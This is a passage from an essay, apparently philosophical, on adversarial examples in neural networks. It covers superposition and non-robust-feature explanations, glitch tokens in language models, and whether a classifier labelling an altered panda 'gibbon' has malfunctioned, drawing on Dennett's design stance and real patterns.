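The experiments also suggest why attacks transfer between networks. When the features in the training data were unrelated, networks with different random starting points arranged the classes differently, and only 5% of attacks on one worked on another. When strong correlations in the data forced the networks into nearly the same arrangement, 98% of attacks transferred. Ilyas and colleagues could also explain this, because they too trace transfer to what networks learn from the same data.

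Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, tried to combine the two accounts by proposing that adversarial training makes a network give up its non-robust features, which leaves fewer features to store and therefore less superposition. Elimadi used the same kind of network as Gorton and Lewis, with 100 features and 20 dimensions, but made 30 features strong and 70 weak, with the weak ones representing non-robust features. After adversarial training, the network had dropped exactly those 70 at each of the four sparsity levels tested, while an ordinary network dropped none at two of these levels.

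The experiment's design made this striking match likely. The strong features were 30 times as strong as the weak ones, and the attacker could make a change up to a tenth the size of the whole input. That was several times larger than a weak feature at full strength, so storing weak features offered a network little benefit. The non-robust features in real photographs are supposed to be highly predictive. Elimadi acknowledges that the weak features only approximate them and that the result needs testing on real networks.

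The two accounts are also in some tension. Ilyas and colleagues attribute a feature's brittleness to how the pattern itself responds to small changes in the image, while Stevinson and colleagues think it depends on how the network stores the feature. On their account, the same feature could be robust in a network that stores it separately and brittle in one that stores it in an overlapping direction.

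### Whether superposition explains attacks on real classifiers

Nobody knows the full list of features in a real image classifier, so researchers estimate it. They often use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild the first network's activations by combining a few directions at a time from a long list. These directions may or may not be the features the first network uses.

Gorton and Lewis trained sparse autoencoders on several versions of ResNet18 that differed in how robust they were to attack. The autoencoders rebuilt the activations of the more robust versions more accurately, as we would expect if those versions had less superposition. Adversarial training might also make activations easier to rebuild for some other reason. Gorton and Lewis could not think of one, but Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, object that nobody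 has tested for such confounding factors.

In another test, Gorton and Lewis counted how many of the autoencoder's directions were active. In the last part of the network they studied, an ordinary image activated about 126, and an image from a strong multi-step attack activated about 351. This fits the idea that attackers trigger many features at once. But an image from a simpler one-step attack activated only about 128, which that idea doesn't easily explain unless the simpler attack often failed.

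These results also do not show whether superposition causes vulnerability or the other way around. Gorton and Lewis could change a real network's robustness and measure the effect on their estimate of superposition, but they had no way to change the superposition and measure the effect on robustness. They therefore could not tell how much of the vulnerability superposition causes, though they thought it might be the main cause.

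Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, used a different estimate and got a different result. They also started from a sparse autoencoder, but measured how evenly the network spreads its activity over the directions, and used this to calculate how many neurons the network would need to store the same features without interference. They reasoned that if superposition caused vulnerability, adversarial training should reduce this number.

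The estimated number of features sometimes increased as the network became more robust. This happened when the task was easy and the network had plenty of capacity, but the number fell when the task was hard or capacity was limited. Bereska and colleagues took the increase to contradict the hypothesis that superposition causes vulnerability. If the estimate is sound, the increase does show that more robust networks don't always have fewer features. But a network could store more features and still be more robust if it arranged them so that attackers found the interference harder to exploit.

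Stevinson and colleagues avoided autoencoders by looking only at a classifier's final layer, where the weights give the direction for each class. They trained vision transformers to classify images, with a narrow layer just before the final one. One perturbation that made a classifier call a truck a car also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship". The overlaps between the class directions predicted these side effects. The correlation between predicted and actual side effects was 0.89 when the ten CIFAR-10 classes had to share two dimensions, but only 0.16 when they had ten.

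Networks without a narrow layer can show the same effect. Weight decay, a common training technique that keeps the weights small, can lead a network to use far fewer dimensions than it has. As stronger weight decay reduced the number of dimensions in use from 29 to 6, the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79.

But Shi and colleagues note that the vision transformers' robustness to attack stayed low and roughly constant as the layer widened. So attacks still succeeded when overlap in the final layer explained little about them. The attacks may have exploited overlapping features in earlier layers, which Stevinson and colleagues did not measure in this experiment, or worked in some other way.

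Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable but may not be necessary. This seems right for the small networks, where removing the overlap removed the attacks. Shi and colleagues say it is unresolved how common the mechanism is in large classifiers and whether it is necessary there. Nobody has established how many real attacks depend on interference, useful hidden patterns or quirks of a single network, and one attack could well use all three.

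The answer affects how we should describe the altered panda. If its perturbation contains patterns that are common in pictures of gibbons, it is fairly natural to say the picture resembles a gibbon to the network. That description is less natural if the "gibbon" reading is a sum of faint signals from features unrelated to gibbons. In that case, the later layers receive the same kind of signal that a gibbon would cause, but little in the picture corresponds to it.

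### Glitch tokens

Glitch tokens need a different explanation because they do not depend on many small changes adding up. They became widely known in early 2023, when researchers studying the vocabularies of GPT-2 and GPT-3 noticed strange entries such as "SolidGoldMagikarp". When they asked a version of GPT-3 to repeat this string, it answered "distribute". Other strings made it insult the user or reply that it could not hear.

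"SolidGoldMagikarp" is the username of a member of a Reddit forum where people count upwards together, one number per comment. Some members had posted tens of thousands of comments. The likely explanation is that the text used to build the vocabulary included these comments, so the username became a token of its own, but the text used to train the model left most of them out.

A language model starts by replacing each token with an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the token. The embeddings begin as random numbers, and training adjusts a token's embedding when the token appears in the input. If the token almost never appears, its embedding stays close to its random starting values, and later layers receive numbers they have not been trained to process. The model has also had almost no training in producing the token, so it may be unable even to repeat it.

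The details vary between models. GPT-2 uses the same embeddings to read tokens and to choose its output. Training therefore changed the embeddings of its unused tokens, making the model less and less likely to output them, but taught the model nothing about what they meant.

Besides usernames, such tokens can come from the procedure that builds most vocabularies. It repeatedly merges short pieces of text into longer ones and can leave intermediate pieces behind. One example is "rastructure", which is left over from forming "Infrastructure". In running text, the longer token normally replaces the shorter one, so the shorter one rarely appears in the model's input.

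In *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models*, Li et al. (2024) searched for glitch tokens systematically and examined 7,895 of them from a range of open and commercial models. They found that the tokens' embeddings tend to cluster, and built a detector that uses this clustering.

*GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi et al., 2026) tested every token in the vocabularies of ten models. It asked each model to repeat the token, spell it and count its characters, and classed the token as a glitch token if the model failed any of these tasks. On average, 14.88% of tokens met this definition. It is much broader than the one used here, since a model can miscount the letters in a word that appeared many times in its training data. The figure therefore does not mean that training neglected a seventh of the vocabulary. But the problem has not gone away, and the paper cites reports of glitch tokens in GPT-6 and Claude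 Opus 5.

They also found a way to repair most of these tokens without changing the model. Their program replaces a glitch token with several ordinary tokens that spell the same string. For example, one model described an icon library when it read "fort awesome", but a game about building forts when it read "fortawesome", a single glitch token. After the program split the token, the model gave the relevant answer. Across the ten models, this method fixed 85.10% of the glitch tokens.

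In these cases, the model could already handle the string when it was read differently. The altered panda image can't be fixed this way because the classifier has only one way to read its pixels.

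## Whether the network has malfunctioned

The label "gibbon" is wrong for the altered picture of a panda, but whether the classifier malfunctioned depends on what gives it its function. Philosophers and engineers have several accounts of this, and the table applies five of them to the picture.

| What fixes the function | What the classifier is supposed to do | Is "gibbon" a malfunction? |
|---|---|---|
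| The program's arithmetic | Multiply and add numbers as instructed | No |
| The training objective | Keep the average loss low on pictures like the training set | No, because one picture hardly affects the average |
| The intentions of designers and users | Report what pictures show | Yes, unless they accepted failures under attack |
| The history that shaped the network | Respond to whatever lowered the loss in training | Probably not, if the picture contains patterns the network learned from |
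| A part's contribution to a larger system | Help to produce the ability we want to explain | It depends on which ability we choose |

### What the classifier is supposed to do

The easiest standard for a network to meet is doing its programmed arithmetic correctly. *Exploiting Errors for Efficiency* (2018), a survey of computing systems that tolerate mistakes, defines a specification as the set of input-output pairs that developers and users accept, and counts a computation as correct if it never produces a pair outside that set. If the specification is only to multiply and add certain numbers in a certain order, "gibbon" is the correct output for the altered panda, and "panda" would be an error. Engineers use this standard to check that a network's answers stay the same when they move it to a new chip, but a network that labelled every picture "gibbon" could also meet it.

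*Miscomputation in software* (2017) includes a dialogue about this standard. One character defends Google Translate by saying that it "simply followed the specification of its machine learning algorithms". The other replies that this would be a defence if the specification had been to run a learning algorithm on text from the Ukrainian internet, but it seems doubtful that it was. The dialogue also includes the opposite complaint, that "do an accurate translation" is closer to a marketing slogan than a specification.

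To meet the training objective, a network must do more than carry out its arithmetic correctly, but it only has to succeed on average. *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (2024) defines this kind of success exactly. A network computes a function "ε-correctly" if it gives the right output for at least a fraction 1 − ε of the possible inputs, where ε is less than 0.5, and it may always be wrong on the rest. This definition counts every input equally, whereas training gives more weight to the kinds of picture that appear more often.

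Suppose a classifier mislabels 50,000 of a million photographs, and an altered photograph of a panda adds one more error. Its average accuracy has hardly changed, so by this standard it has not malfunctioned. But by the same standard, no single error would count as a malfunction, even on an ordinary photograph. If altered photographs became common, average accuracy would fall sharply and the classifier would count as malfunctioning, even though its weights had not changed.

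Designers and users want the classifier to report what a picture shows, so by their standard, labelling the panda a "gibbon" is a failure. But what they want can be vague. *Feature Interactions on Steroids* (2021) contrasts a program that writes captions for images with one that computes taxes. A tax return is either correct or wrong, and developers can specify what each component should do. They have no such specification for captions, so it is hard to say which component is at fault when a caption is bad. The panda is an easier case because people can reject "gibbon" without a written specification.

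Dennett thought that intentions determine what counts as a mistake. In *Evolution, Error and Intentionality* (1988), he described the coin detector of an American vending machine, which goes into the same state whether someone inserts a quarter or a good enough slug, a worthless piece of metal made to pass for a coin. Only the intentions of the people who build, own and use the detector make it a quarter detector and not a quarter-or-slug detector. If they move it to Panama, where the quarter-balboa has the same weight and size, American quarters become the slugs, and accepting one is now a mistake even though the machine hasn't changed.

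A slug, a fake coin used to fool a vending machine, is a kind of adversarial input. Dennett remarked that no mechanism is foolproof and that owners are wise to tolerate a few slugs if a better detector would cost more than it saved. Users of a classifier could accept a similar trade-off. Someone sorting holiday photographs may not care about attacks, while someone buying a system to read road signs probably does, so the same wrong label could be an accepted loss for the first user and a malfunction for the second.

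The philosophers Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander instead argue that a thing's function depends on its history. Hearts have the function of pumping blood because earlier hearts pumped blood, which helps explain why hearts exist today. A trained network does not obviously have the right kind of history. Nanay (2006), in *Symmetry between the intentionality of minds and machines?*, cites David Hull's definition of selection as repeated cycles of copying, in which interaction with the environment makes some things leave more copies than others. Ordinary training does not fit this definition, because it repeatedly adjusts a single network.

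Training may nevertheless be a better basis for functions than natural selection. Nanay discusses Elliott Sober's objection that selection only eliminates organisms and therefore can't explain why a survivor has the traits it has. Training changes the network's own weights in whatever direction lowers the loss, so it explains why this network responds as it does.

Training shaped the network to respond to anything that predicted the labels. If the altered panda image contains the hidden patterns that Ilyas and colleagues found, the network is responding to them much as it was trained to, and has not malfunctioned. If interference between features produced the answer instead, some units that learned to detect gibbons are active when the image contains no trace of one.

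A classifier that mislabels an adversarial image may not be malfunctioning. Floridi, Fresco and Primiero (2014), in *On malfunctioning software*, quote Neander's view that a part malfunctions when it *cannot* do what it was selected for. A sound anti-aircraft missile may miss, but one that cannot hit its target is defective. They add that a missile designed for slow aircraft isn't defective just because it cannot hit a modern jet. Someone defending the classifier could similarly argue that training prepared it only for unaltered photographs, so failing on one altered by an attacker isn't a malfunction.

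Robert Cummins defined a part's function as what it contributes to some ability of the whole, regardless of the part's history. *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (2024) applies a related idea to neural networks, and argues that we can assess whether a network fulfils its purpose only by breaking it into components and finding what each contributes. When a group of units that raises the score for "gibbon" does so for the altered panda, it makes its usual contribution to the classifier's choice of label, but it does not contribute to recognizing animals correctly. Millikan objected that Cummins's account makes malfunction hard to explain, since a part that contributes nothing seems to have no function to fail at. Paul Davies replied that accounts based on history have the same problem.

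Finding the failed part can also be a practical problem. *From Concepts to Actual Causes* (2026) argues that current methods of tracing malfunctions in robots controlled by large neural networks can miss the cause, because they look only at immediate effects and allow backup components to mask what a part did. The argument rests on a toy example, with no experiments on real robots. In the case of the altered panda, there may be no failed part to find. If several hundred overlapping features each add a hundredth to a false reading, each makes the same small contribution it would make to any other picture.

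### Bacteria and magnets

A mechanism can produce a bad result because it is faulty or because conditions are abnormal. The philosopher Fred Dretske discussed an example of the second kind in 1986. Some marine bacteria contain tiny magnets that line them up with the Earth's magnetic field. In the Northern Hemisphere, they swim towards geomagnetic north when there is too much oxygen. *Magnetic Misfits*, an article from the Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution, explains that this also takes them down to water with the oxygen level they prefer. A bar magnet held near the water can lead them up to the surface, where the oxygen may kill them.

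A bacterium that follows the bar magnet is not broken. Its magnets line up with the local field as they always do, and a healthy neighbour would swim the same way. If its magnets had never formed properly, it would get lost in ordinary water too. Dretske also noticed that we can describe the function of the magnets in two ways. Beside the bar magnet, they are right if they are supposed to indicate the direction of the field, but wrong if they are supposed to indicate where there is less oxygen.

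Unusual behaviour alone does not show that a mechanism is faulty. The WHOI article reports that one bacterium from a pond in Massachusetts, nicknamed the barbell, swims the "wrong" way even with no bar magnet around, while bacteria living alongside it swim the usual way. The barbell could be defective, or it could use the magnetic field in a way nobody understands yet.

Like the misled bacterium, the classifier works again as soon as the disturbance is gone. How close the resemblance is depends on what the perturbation does. If it adds hidden patterns that normally accompany gibbons, it is like the bar magnet, which adds a real field of the kind the bacteria normally follow. If it works by interference, it is more like hundreds of small nudges that together turn a compass needle when there is no field in that direction. Nakkiran's adversarial examples, which fool one network and hardly any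 others, are like a disturbance that turns one bacterium while its neighbours swim on. They are the closest of the three to a faulty mechanism, although each network probably has faults of this kind.

The original panda is weak evidence for the bar magnet comparison. When Goodfellow and colleagues gave the classifier the perturbation without the photograph, it classified it as "nematode", a kind of worm, with low confidence. A bar magnet works by itself, but this perturbation did not produce "gibbon" without the panda photograph. This is not very surprising, because the attack was designed only to make "panda" less likely, without targeting "gibbon".

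An important difference is that the bar magnet overwhelms the only evidence the bacteria have about which way to swim, while the altered photograph still contains everything a viewer needs to recognize a panda.

### Dysfunction and misfunction

Floridi and colleagues distinguish two ways an artefact can malfunction. It dysfunctions if it does its job less reliably or less well than we can justifiably expect from things of its type. For example, a car's starter motor with a few missing teeth will sometimes fail to start the car. An artefact misfunctions if it can do its job but also has an unwanted effect that comparable things avoid, like a film camera that takes good pictures but overheats and might burn someone.

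Floridi, Fresco and Primiero argue in "On Malfunctioning Software" that software cannot dysfunction. Suppose a programmer tries to write a program that multiplies two numbers but accidentally writes one that adds them. Every copy will add equally reliably. The programmer made a mistake, but the program does what its actual design determines. If a scratched disc corrupts one copy, the hardware is at fault.

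This argument works for exact copies of the classifier, which all label the altered panda "gibbon". It is less clear for networks trained with the same code and data but from different random starting points. Their weights differ, so one may misclassify a picture that the others get right. If we count these networks as the same type, that one is less reliable than the others on that picture. But the others misclassify other pictures, so it need not be less reliable overall.

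De Haas and Houkes (2025), in *Can't Software Malfunction?*, reject the argument even for ordinary software. They think it assumes that a program is self-contained and that its engineer completely controls what the machine does. In practice, software is too complex for anyone to find every fault, and many people and other systems affect how it runs. They conclude that software can perform badly without either a hardware failure or a design error. Complete control is an even less plausible assumption for a neural network, because nobody writes its weights.

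Misfunction fits adversarial inputs better than dysfunction, though imperfectly. We could say that the classifier does its job on ordinary photographs, but its design has the unwanted effect of letting strangers choose its answers. Someone might object that the job is to label pictures correctly, so a wrong label can't be a side effect. Floridi and colleagues answer a similar objection about the camera, that its function is to take pictures without hurting anyone. They reply that if the function had to include avoiding every unwanted effect, the list would never end. They prefer to treat safety as a constraint on how the camera does its job. Resistance to attack could be such a constraint, because attackers can always invent another method to add to the list.

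An unwanted effect is then a misfunction if it is avoidable. Floridi and colleagues do not count a petrol car's exhaust fumes as a misfunction, because for a long time nobody could offer a comparable car without them. An oven that scorches the kitchen floor does misfunction, because other ovens leave the floor unharmed. They allow that such judgments may change, as when clean cars become widely available at a similar cost.

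By this test, GoogLeNet's weakness in 2014 was more like exhaust fumes than a scorched floor, because nobody had a comparable classifier that resisted attack. Today's robust classifiers resist many attacks, but they are only partly comparable because they lose some ordinary accuracy and still fail often. It is therefore not yet clear whether an ordinary classifier that fails under attack misfunctions. A better robust classifier could settle the question without any change to the ordinary one.

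In *Miscomputation*, Fresco and Primiero (2013) argued that malfunction, in the sense philosophers apply to artefacts, is only one of several ways a computation can go wrong. The classifier could therefore have gone wrong without malfunctioning.

### Whose design the design stance consults

In Dennett's design stance, we predict that parts will perform their functions, which raises the question of who or what assigned those functions. Vermaas, Carrara and colleagues (2010), in *The Design Stance and Its Artefacts*, argue that Dennett combined two stances and that we need both. In the teleological design stance, we assign functions to the parts according to our own purposes. In the intentional designer stance, we look for the functions that a designer assigned, and we have to treat the designer as a rational agent with beliefs and goals.

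Investigators of a gas explosion use the teleological design stance when they say that a light switch functioned as a detonator, although nobody designed it to be one. Archaeologists sometimes need the other stance. Certain Babylonian vessels contained iron and copper and could have worked as batteries. But they may instead have held sacred scrolls, which their makers believed these metals would protect from divine terror. Archaeologists could not reach this explanation by asking only what the vessels would be good for.

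The two stances can lead to opposite verdicts on the altered panda, even when the people taking them agree about everything that happened inside the network. Someone who considers what GoogLeNet's engineers wanted will call "gibbon" a failure. An attacker can treat the network's sensitivity to small changes as a trigger, just as the investigators treated the switch as a detonator, and count "gibbon" as a success.

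Lynne Rudder Baker argued that Dennett's design stance tends to collapse into the intentional stance if malfunction depends on what designers or users intend, and into the physical stance if it does not. This is less of a problem for the classifier than it looks, because saying that the classifier malfunctioned may require ascribing intentions to the engineers, but not to the classifier.

However, the engineers' intentions leave a lot unexplained. The engineers chose the network's architecture, data and loss, but nobody decided which patterns should count as signs of a gibbon. One proposal is to treat the training process as the designer, as biologists sometimes treat evolution as the designer of a wing. On this view, training designed the classifier to sort pictures like those in its training set.

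We can treat training as a designer without giving it a mind. Vermaas and colleagues mention a possible "design-design" stance, in which someone predicts a spider's web by taking the design stance towards both the web and the spider. Someone could do the same with a network and the process that trained it. Von Bülow (2014), in *Natural Selection and Dennett's Stances*, makes a related argument against Dennett's view that we can fully understand natural selection only from the intentional stance. Von Bülow argues that the idea of "Mother Nature's beliefs" adds nothing to the explanation, and proposes a simpler stance for selection processes. Similarly, training reduces a loss, and ascribing beliefs about pandas to it would explain nothing more.

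Treating training as the designer also explains why we trust the classifier on new photographs. Vermaas and colleagues describe Millikan's argument that if an animal had come to behave rationally purely by accident, it would be foolish to expect the behaviour to continue. Design gives us a reason to expect that it will. Training repeatedly pushed the network towards the right label on ordinary photographs, so we have good reason to expect the right label on the next ordinary photograph. Training did nothing comparable for photographs that an attacker has altered.

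But training on ordinary photographs does not determine whether the network's function is to report pandas or to report the patterns that accompany pandas. Either would lower the loss on the same pictures, and the two give different results only when someone alters a picture. Dennett gave a similar example, in which a tribe uses the word "glug" for an explosive gas in its marshes. The only such gas they have met is methane. When visitors show them acetylene, a different gas, they call it "glug" too. Dennett doubted that there was a fact about whether "glug" had meant methane all along or any gas of that general kind. He took the same view of functions. If two different accounts of what something is for are both well supported, no further fact settles which is right.

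### Real patterns and processing artefacts

In the debate about adversarial examples, some researchers say that networks respond to real patterns in the data, and others say that they respond to accidents. The philosopher Cameron Buckner (2020) argued, in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* and in a shorter article in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, that networks may also respond to artefacts, a possibility he thinks the debate has left out. An artefact in this sense is a systematic, reproducible pattern that comes from the interaction between an instrument and the world. Lens flare, for example, appears in a photograph because of how light passes through the lens, and nothing in the scene looks like it.

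Buckner's most detailed example is the Gibbs phenomenon. Engineers often approximate a signal by adding smooth waves of different frequencies. If the signal jumps, the sum overshoots beside the jump. Adding more waves squeezes the overshoot closer to the jump but never removes it. The overshoot therefore indicates accurately where the jump is, but not how strong the signal is there. It might be useful for measuring the timing of heartbeats, but trusting it when calibrating the voltage of a pacemaker could be a dangerous mistake.

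Because of cases like this, Buckner admits that "artefact" is hard to define. If an artefact is an unwanted pattern, then what counts as one depends on what we want to measure. If it is any pattern that an instrument helps to create, then some artefacts are worth keeping.

Alternatively, networks may detect real patterns that people cannot see. Many birds have four types of colour-detecting cell, while most people have three. A patch of plumage that looks dull to us may be striking to another bird because of a real difference in colour. The patterns in the panda picture could be real in the same way. In *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?* (2021), Buckner even argued that networks' verdicts on adversarial examples may be correct, and that critics often compare networks with an inflated idea of human ability.

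Some experiments support a milder version of this claim. Elsayed and colleagues altered pictures in ways that could fool people who saw them only briefly. Zhou and Firestone asked people to guess which labels a computer would give to adversarial pictures, and for most of the pictures the participants guessed well above chance. Zhou and Firestone suggested that networks can identify what something looks like but have never learned to distinguish that from what it seems actually to be. For example, a cloud can look like a dog without anyone thinking it is one. However, many of the pictures were patterns that people can see, whereas nobody sees a gibbon in the altered panda. Even if that photograph contains a real gibbon pattern, "gibbon" is the wrong answer when the question is which animal it shows.

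Buckner recommends distinguishing artefacts from real patterns by triangulation, a method from sociology in which researchers ask the same question with several different methods and trust an answer more if it keeps turning up. Nakkiran's adversarial examples fail this test, since they hardly ever fool a second network. Ordinary adversarial examples fool other networks more often, but that may show only that similar networks share an artefact, just as different cameras all produce lens flare. Triangulation needs methods that differ in the right ways, and Buckner acknowledges that researchers don't yet know which choices in building a network lead to which artefacts.

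Buckner therefore wants a theory that sorts these artefacts into kinds, explains what causes each and shows which ones we can use. There is a precedent in image generators, which used to leave faint checkerboard patterns in their pictures. Researchers traced the patterns to the size of the steps in which the networks built up an image, which let them predict and reduce the patterns.

*The strangest error*, a blog post from the Stuttgart supercomputing centre HLRS, argues that no such theory is possible. It assumes that the theory would have to predict a network's artefacts without running the network. Artefacts are patterns that the trained network has picked up from its data, and there is no reason to expect another method to pick out exactly the same ones. A theory that did so would justify, in general, extending past observations in some ways and not others.

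The philosopher Nelson Goodman argued that no such justification exists. Something is "grue" if it is green before a certain date or blue after it. Every emerald examined before that date fits both "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue". Goodman thought we prefer "green" only because we are used to it. W. V. Quine replied that evolution has shaped us to notice useful similarities, but this does not help much with patterns that people cannot notice. The post concludes that we can't have a theory of artefacts if Goodman's problem has no solution, and that another strange error will replace each one we eliminate.

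The post's standard for a theory is too high. The Gibbs phenomenon follows from the mathematics of adding waves, and nobody had to solve Goodman's problem to prove it. The explanation of the checkerboards was good enough to reduce them, although it didn't justify induction in general. If Goodman's problem ruled out theories of artefacts in neural networks, it would seem to rule out theories of lens flare as well.

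A small theory of this kind exists for adversarial inputs. Stevinson and colleagues could derive the best attack on their artificial networks from how the features overlapped. They had to know how the trained network arranged its features, so they did not predict its weaknesses from the data alone, and their calculation covers only one mechanism. The post may be right that nobody will predict every strange error of every future network, but engineers can work with much less complete predictions.

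A classifier that responds to an artefact has not malfunctioned in the way a broken camera has. Its response is more like lens flare, which a lens produces when it is working normally. Astronomers learn to distinguish flare from stars rather than having the telescope repaired each time flare appears.

### The best case on each side

The case for calling "gibbon" a malfunction starts from the fact that the picture still shows a panda. The bacteria could not have found the right direction beside a bar magnet, and a missile built for slow aircraft has no means of catching a jet. But the panda picture contains all the information the classifier needs, and a person shown the same picture gets the answer right at once. The conditions are not unusual either. Szegedy and colleagues slightly altered a whole set of correctly labelled photographs so that the network labelled them all "ostrich", so almost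 any ordinary photograph seems to be very close to one that the network gets wrong. The classifier's designers and users wanted to know which animal the picture shows, and the classifier gave them the wrong answer.

The best argument against calling this a malfunction is that we normally expect a malfunctioning thing to have stopped working, or to work worse than others of its kind. An unwanted result isn't enough, since a cheap dart gun doesn't malfunction every time it misses. The classifier has never labelled this picture correctly, all its copies give the same answer, and there may be no part that has stopped doing its usual job. With nothing to restore, the only remedy is to train a different network. That network would probably be less accurate on ordinary photographs, because some of the patterns that an attacker exploits also help the classifier label those correctly.

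The second case seems stronger for most adversarial inputs. In Dennett's terms, the altered panda reveals a design weakness rather than a breakdown, so we do not need the physical stance to predict what the classifier will do. The first case shows that the classifier has failed its users, which may be reason enough to stop using it. But a system can fail its users and still have beliefs. A guard who lets in an impostor has failed at the job, and we explain the failure by saying the guard believed the impostor's story.

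## Whether the errors can count as noise

If the label "gibbon" comes from a design weakness, we should predict it from the design stance. We may still be able to say that the classifier believes what ordinary pictures show, if we can count its error on the altered panda as noise. That depends on how much noise a description is allowed, and perhaps also on where the noise comes from.

### Bar codes and bits

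Dennett explained noise in *Real Patterns* with six frames, each a small picture made of ten rows of ninety dots. A program printed ten black dots, then ten white dots, and so on along each row, making five black bars with white gaps, a pattern he called "bar code". The program also got some dots wrong at random, more in some frames than in others. The bars are almost perfect in frame D and still visible in frames A and C, where the noise is 25%. In frame F they have vanished, so readers have to rely on Dennett's statement that the same program made it.

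Dennett resisted saying that the bar code is in all six frames just because we know how he made them. He thought a pattern had to be something that an observer could in principle recognize. To make this precise, he asked how many bits it would take to send a frame to someone else.

The simplest method is to send a bit map, which gives the colour of each dot in turn. That takes 900 bits and works for any frame. The mathematician Gregory Chaitin defined a series as random if no description of it is shorter than the bit map. For frame D, we could send a shorter description, "ten rows of ninety, ten black followed by ten white", followed by a list of exceptions. On Dennett's definition, a series contains a real pattern if it has a description shorter than the bit map, even if nobody has thought of that description yet.

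Dennett gave no bit counts for the noisy frames, but we can work them out. If *k* of the 900 dots are exceptions, the description has to say which *k* dots they are. The number of bits this takes is

log₂ (the number of ways to choose *k* dots out of 900)

There are about 10²¹ ways to choose nine dots, so 70 bits, or yes-or-no answers, are enough to pick out one. If describing the bars and giving the number of exceptions takes another 40 bits, the totals are as follows.

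| Exceptions | Share of the dots | Bits to locate them all | Total with the pattern | Total if we name each exception separately |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1% | 70 | 110 | 130 |
| 90 | 10% | 418 | 458 | 940 |
| 225 | 25% | 725 | 765 | 2,290 |
| 450 | 50% | 895 | 935 | 4,540 |

At 25% noise, the description is still 135 bits shorter than the bit map. The two are equal in length at about 38% noise, and at 50% the description is 35 bits longer. This agrees with Dennett's remark that describing frame F as a bar code would on average take slightly more bits than listing its dots.

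The last column uses a cruder code that lists each exceptional dot by its number. A number up to 900 takes ten bits, so 86 exceptions, just below 10% noise, use up the whole saving. By this code, frames A and C would contain no bar code, although anyone can see the bars. Dennett's definition avoids this dependence on the coding scheme because it requires only that some shorter description exist, but Gładziejewski (2025), in *Real patterns, the predictive mind, and the cognitive construction*, points out that the length of the shortest possible description is not computable.

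Gładziejewski therefore uses a total that we can calculate for any description we already have:

total = bits for the pattern + bits for the exceptions

His example is the 16-digit string 0110111001101110. We could describe it as "01" eight times, which takes 2 bits for the pattern but gets ten digits wrong. At one bit per error, the total is 12. Writing "01101111" twice takes 8 bits and gets two digits wrong, for a total of 10. The bit map takes 16, so the second description is the best of the three.

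But repeating "01101110" twice is a better description, which Gładziejewski does not list. It takes 8 bits and gets every digit right. The two errors that looked like noise came from a poor choice of pattern. Counting one bit per error is also a simplification, because it leaves out the bits needed to specify where the errors are. If we include those bits, his first two descriptions are almost equal, at about 15 bits each.

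The noise in the frames may also contain a pattern. Dennett noted in a footnote that a computer's "random number generator" is a short program whose output only looks random. Anyone who knew the generator and its starting value could therefore reproduce the wrong dots in every frame exactly, including frame F. By Chaitin's definition those dots are probably not random, but nobody could tell this by looking at them.

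### Three attitudes to noise

Dennett distinguished three ways to treat the exceptions. We can list them, saying that frame A is a bar code except for dots 7, 8, 11 and so on. We can state only their rate, saying that frames A and C are both bar codes with 25% noise, although they differ dot by dot. Or we can ignore them and just say that frame A is a bar code.

We could describe an image classifier's performance in three ways: list the photographs it gets wrong, say that it gets about 5% of photographs wrong, or ignore the errors and say that it labels what it sees. Only the list loses no information, but it may be very long. Stating a rate is useful as long as future errors come at about the same rate, and ignoring the errors is reasonable as long as they do little harm. An opponent can break both conditions by making errors more frequent and more harmful.

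Dennett thought scientists accept noisy descriptions all the time. Economists treat people in a market as perfectly rational and perfectly informed, and biologists speak of a single gene "for" a trait. He thought a simplification could be worth having even with a high error rate if it made prediction much easier.

### Jones and Brown

Dennett illustrated what it means to allow for errors by imagining two people who bet on the next dot in a series. Jones bets on the bar code, accounts for a certain share of errors when he looks for odds, and makes money. Brown has noticed a regularity in the dots that Jones treats as noise, so his pattern is more complicated, but he expects only about 5% errors.

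Brown tells Jones that what Jones calls noise is pattern, and that the bar code Jones sees is only an appearance. Jones answers that Brown has to work much harder for each prediction, while Jones's simpler system lets him make more bets and may be making him richer. He says he would be broke if his pattern were an illusion. Dennett thought both patterns could be real. Which one suits us depends on how quickly and reliably we can recognize it, how dangerous errors are, and how much effort we can spend on prediction.

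Jones and Brown bet on dots that nobody chose to make them lose. The following illustration, which is not Dennett's, gives Jones an opponent. Jones now bets on a classifier's labels by looking at each picture and predicting the correct one. He is right about 99% of ordinary pictures, but only 5% of the pictures that the opponent has chosen. If *q* is the share of pictures that the opponent chooses, then

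share of bets that Jones wins = 0.99 − 0.94*q*

At even stakes, Jones breaks even when he wins half his bets, which happens when *q* is about 52%. He can therefore avoid losing money, on average, against an opponent who chooses every second picture.

The result is very different if Jones risks 50 to win 1. Someone who is right 99% of the time could risk up to 99 to win 1 without losing money on average, so these odds are attractive. With no opponent, Jones would gain about 490 on a thousand bets. But he has to win 50 bets out of 51, or about 98%, to break even, and he falls to that rate when *q* is only about 1%. If the opponent chooses 20 of the thousand pictures, Jones loses about 470.

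Many practical uses of a classifier are more like the second bet. Each road sign that a car classifies correctly helps the driver a little, but one misclassified sign could do great harm.

Jones could ask for better odds if he knew *q*. But the opponent sets *q* and can change it at any time, so Jones's past results are a poor guide. Refusing doubtful pictures would not help much either, because altered pictures can look ordinary. The opponent can also wait for the largest bets, and then even one chosen picture in a thousand might ruin Jones.

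### How rare the errors are

One reason to call adversarial errors noise is that people hardly ever meet them by accident. In *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023) found small perturbations that fooled a standard ImageNet classifier on 94.2% of photographs. On each of these photographs, they then tried 2,000 random perturbations up to ten times as large as the one that had fooled the classifier. For 97.5% of these photographs, none of the random perturbations produced an error.

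Sutton and colleagues call a classifier like this "probabilistically stable". As we saw, the effects of random changes to many pixels mostly cancel. We can also think of a picture as a point in a space with one dimension for each pixel value, or about 150,000 for these photographs. Sutton and colleagues proved that if the boundary between "panda" and another label is flat, the chance that a random change crosses it shrinks exponentially as the number of dimensions grows.

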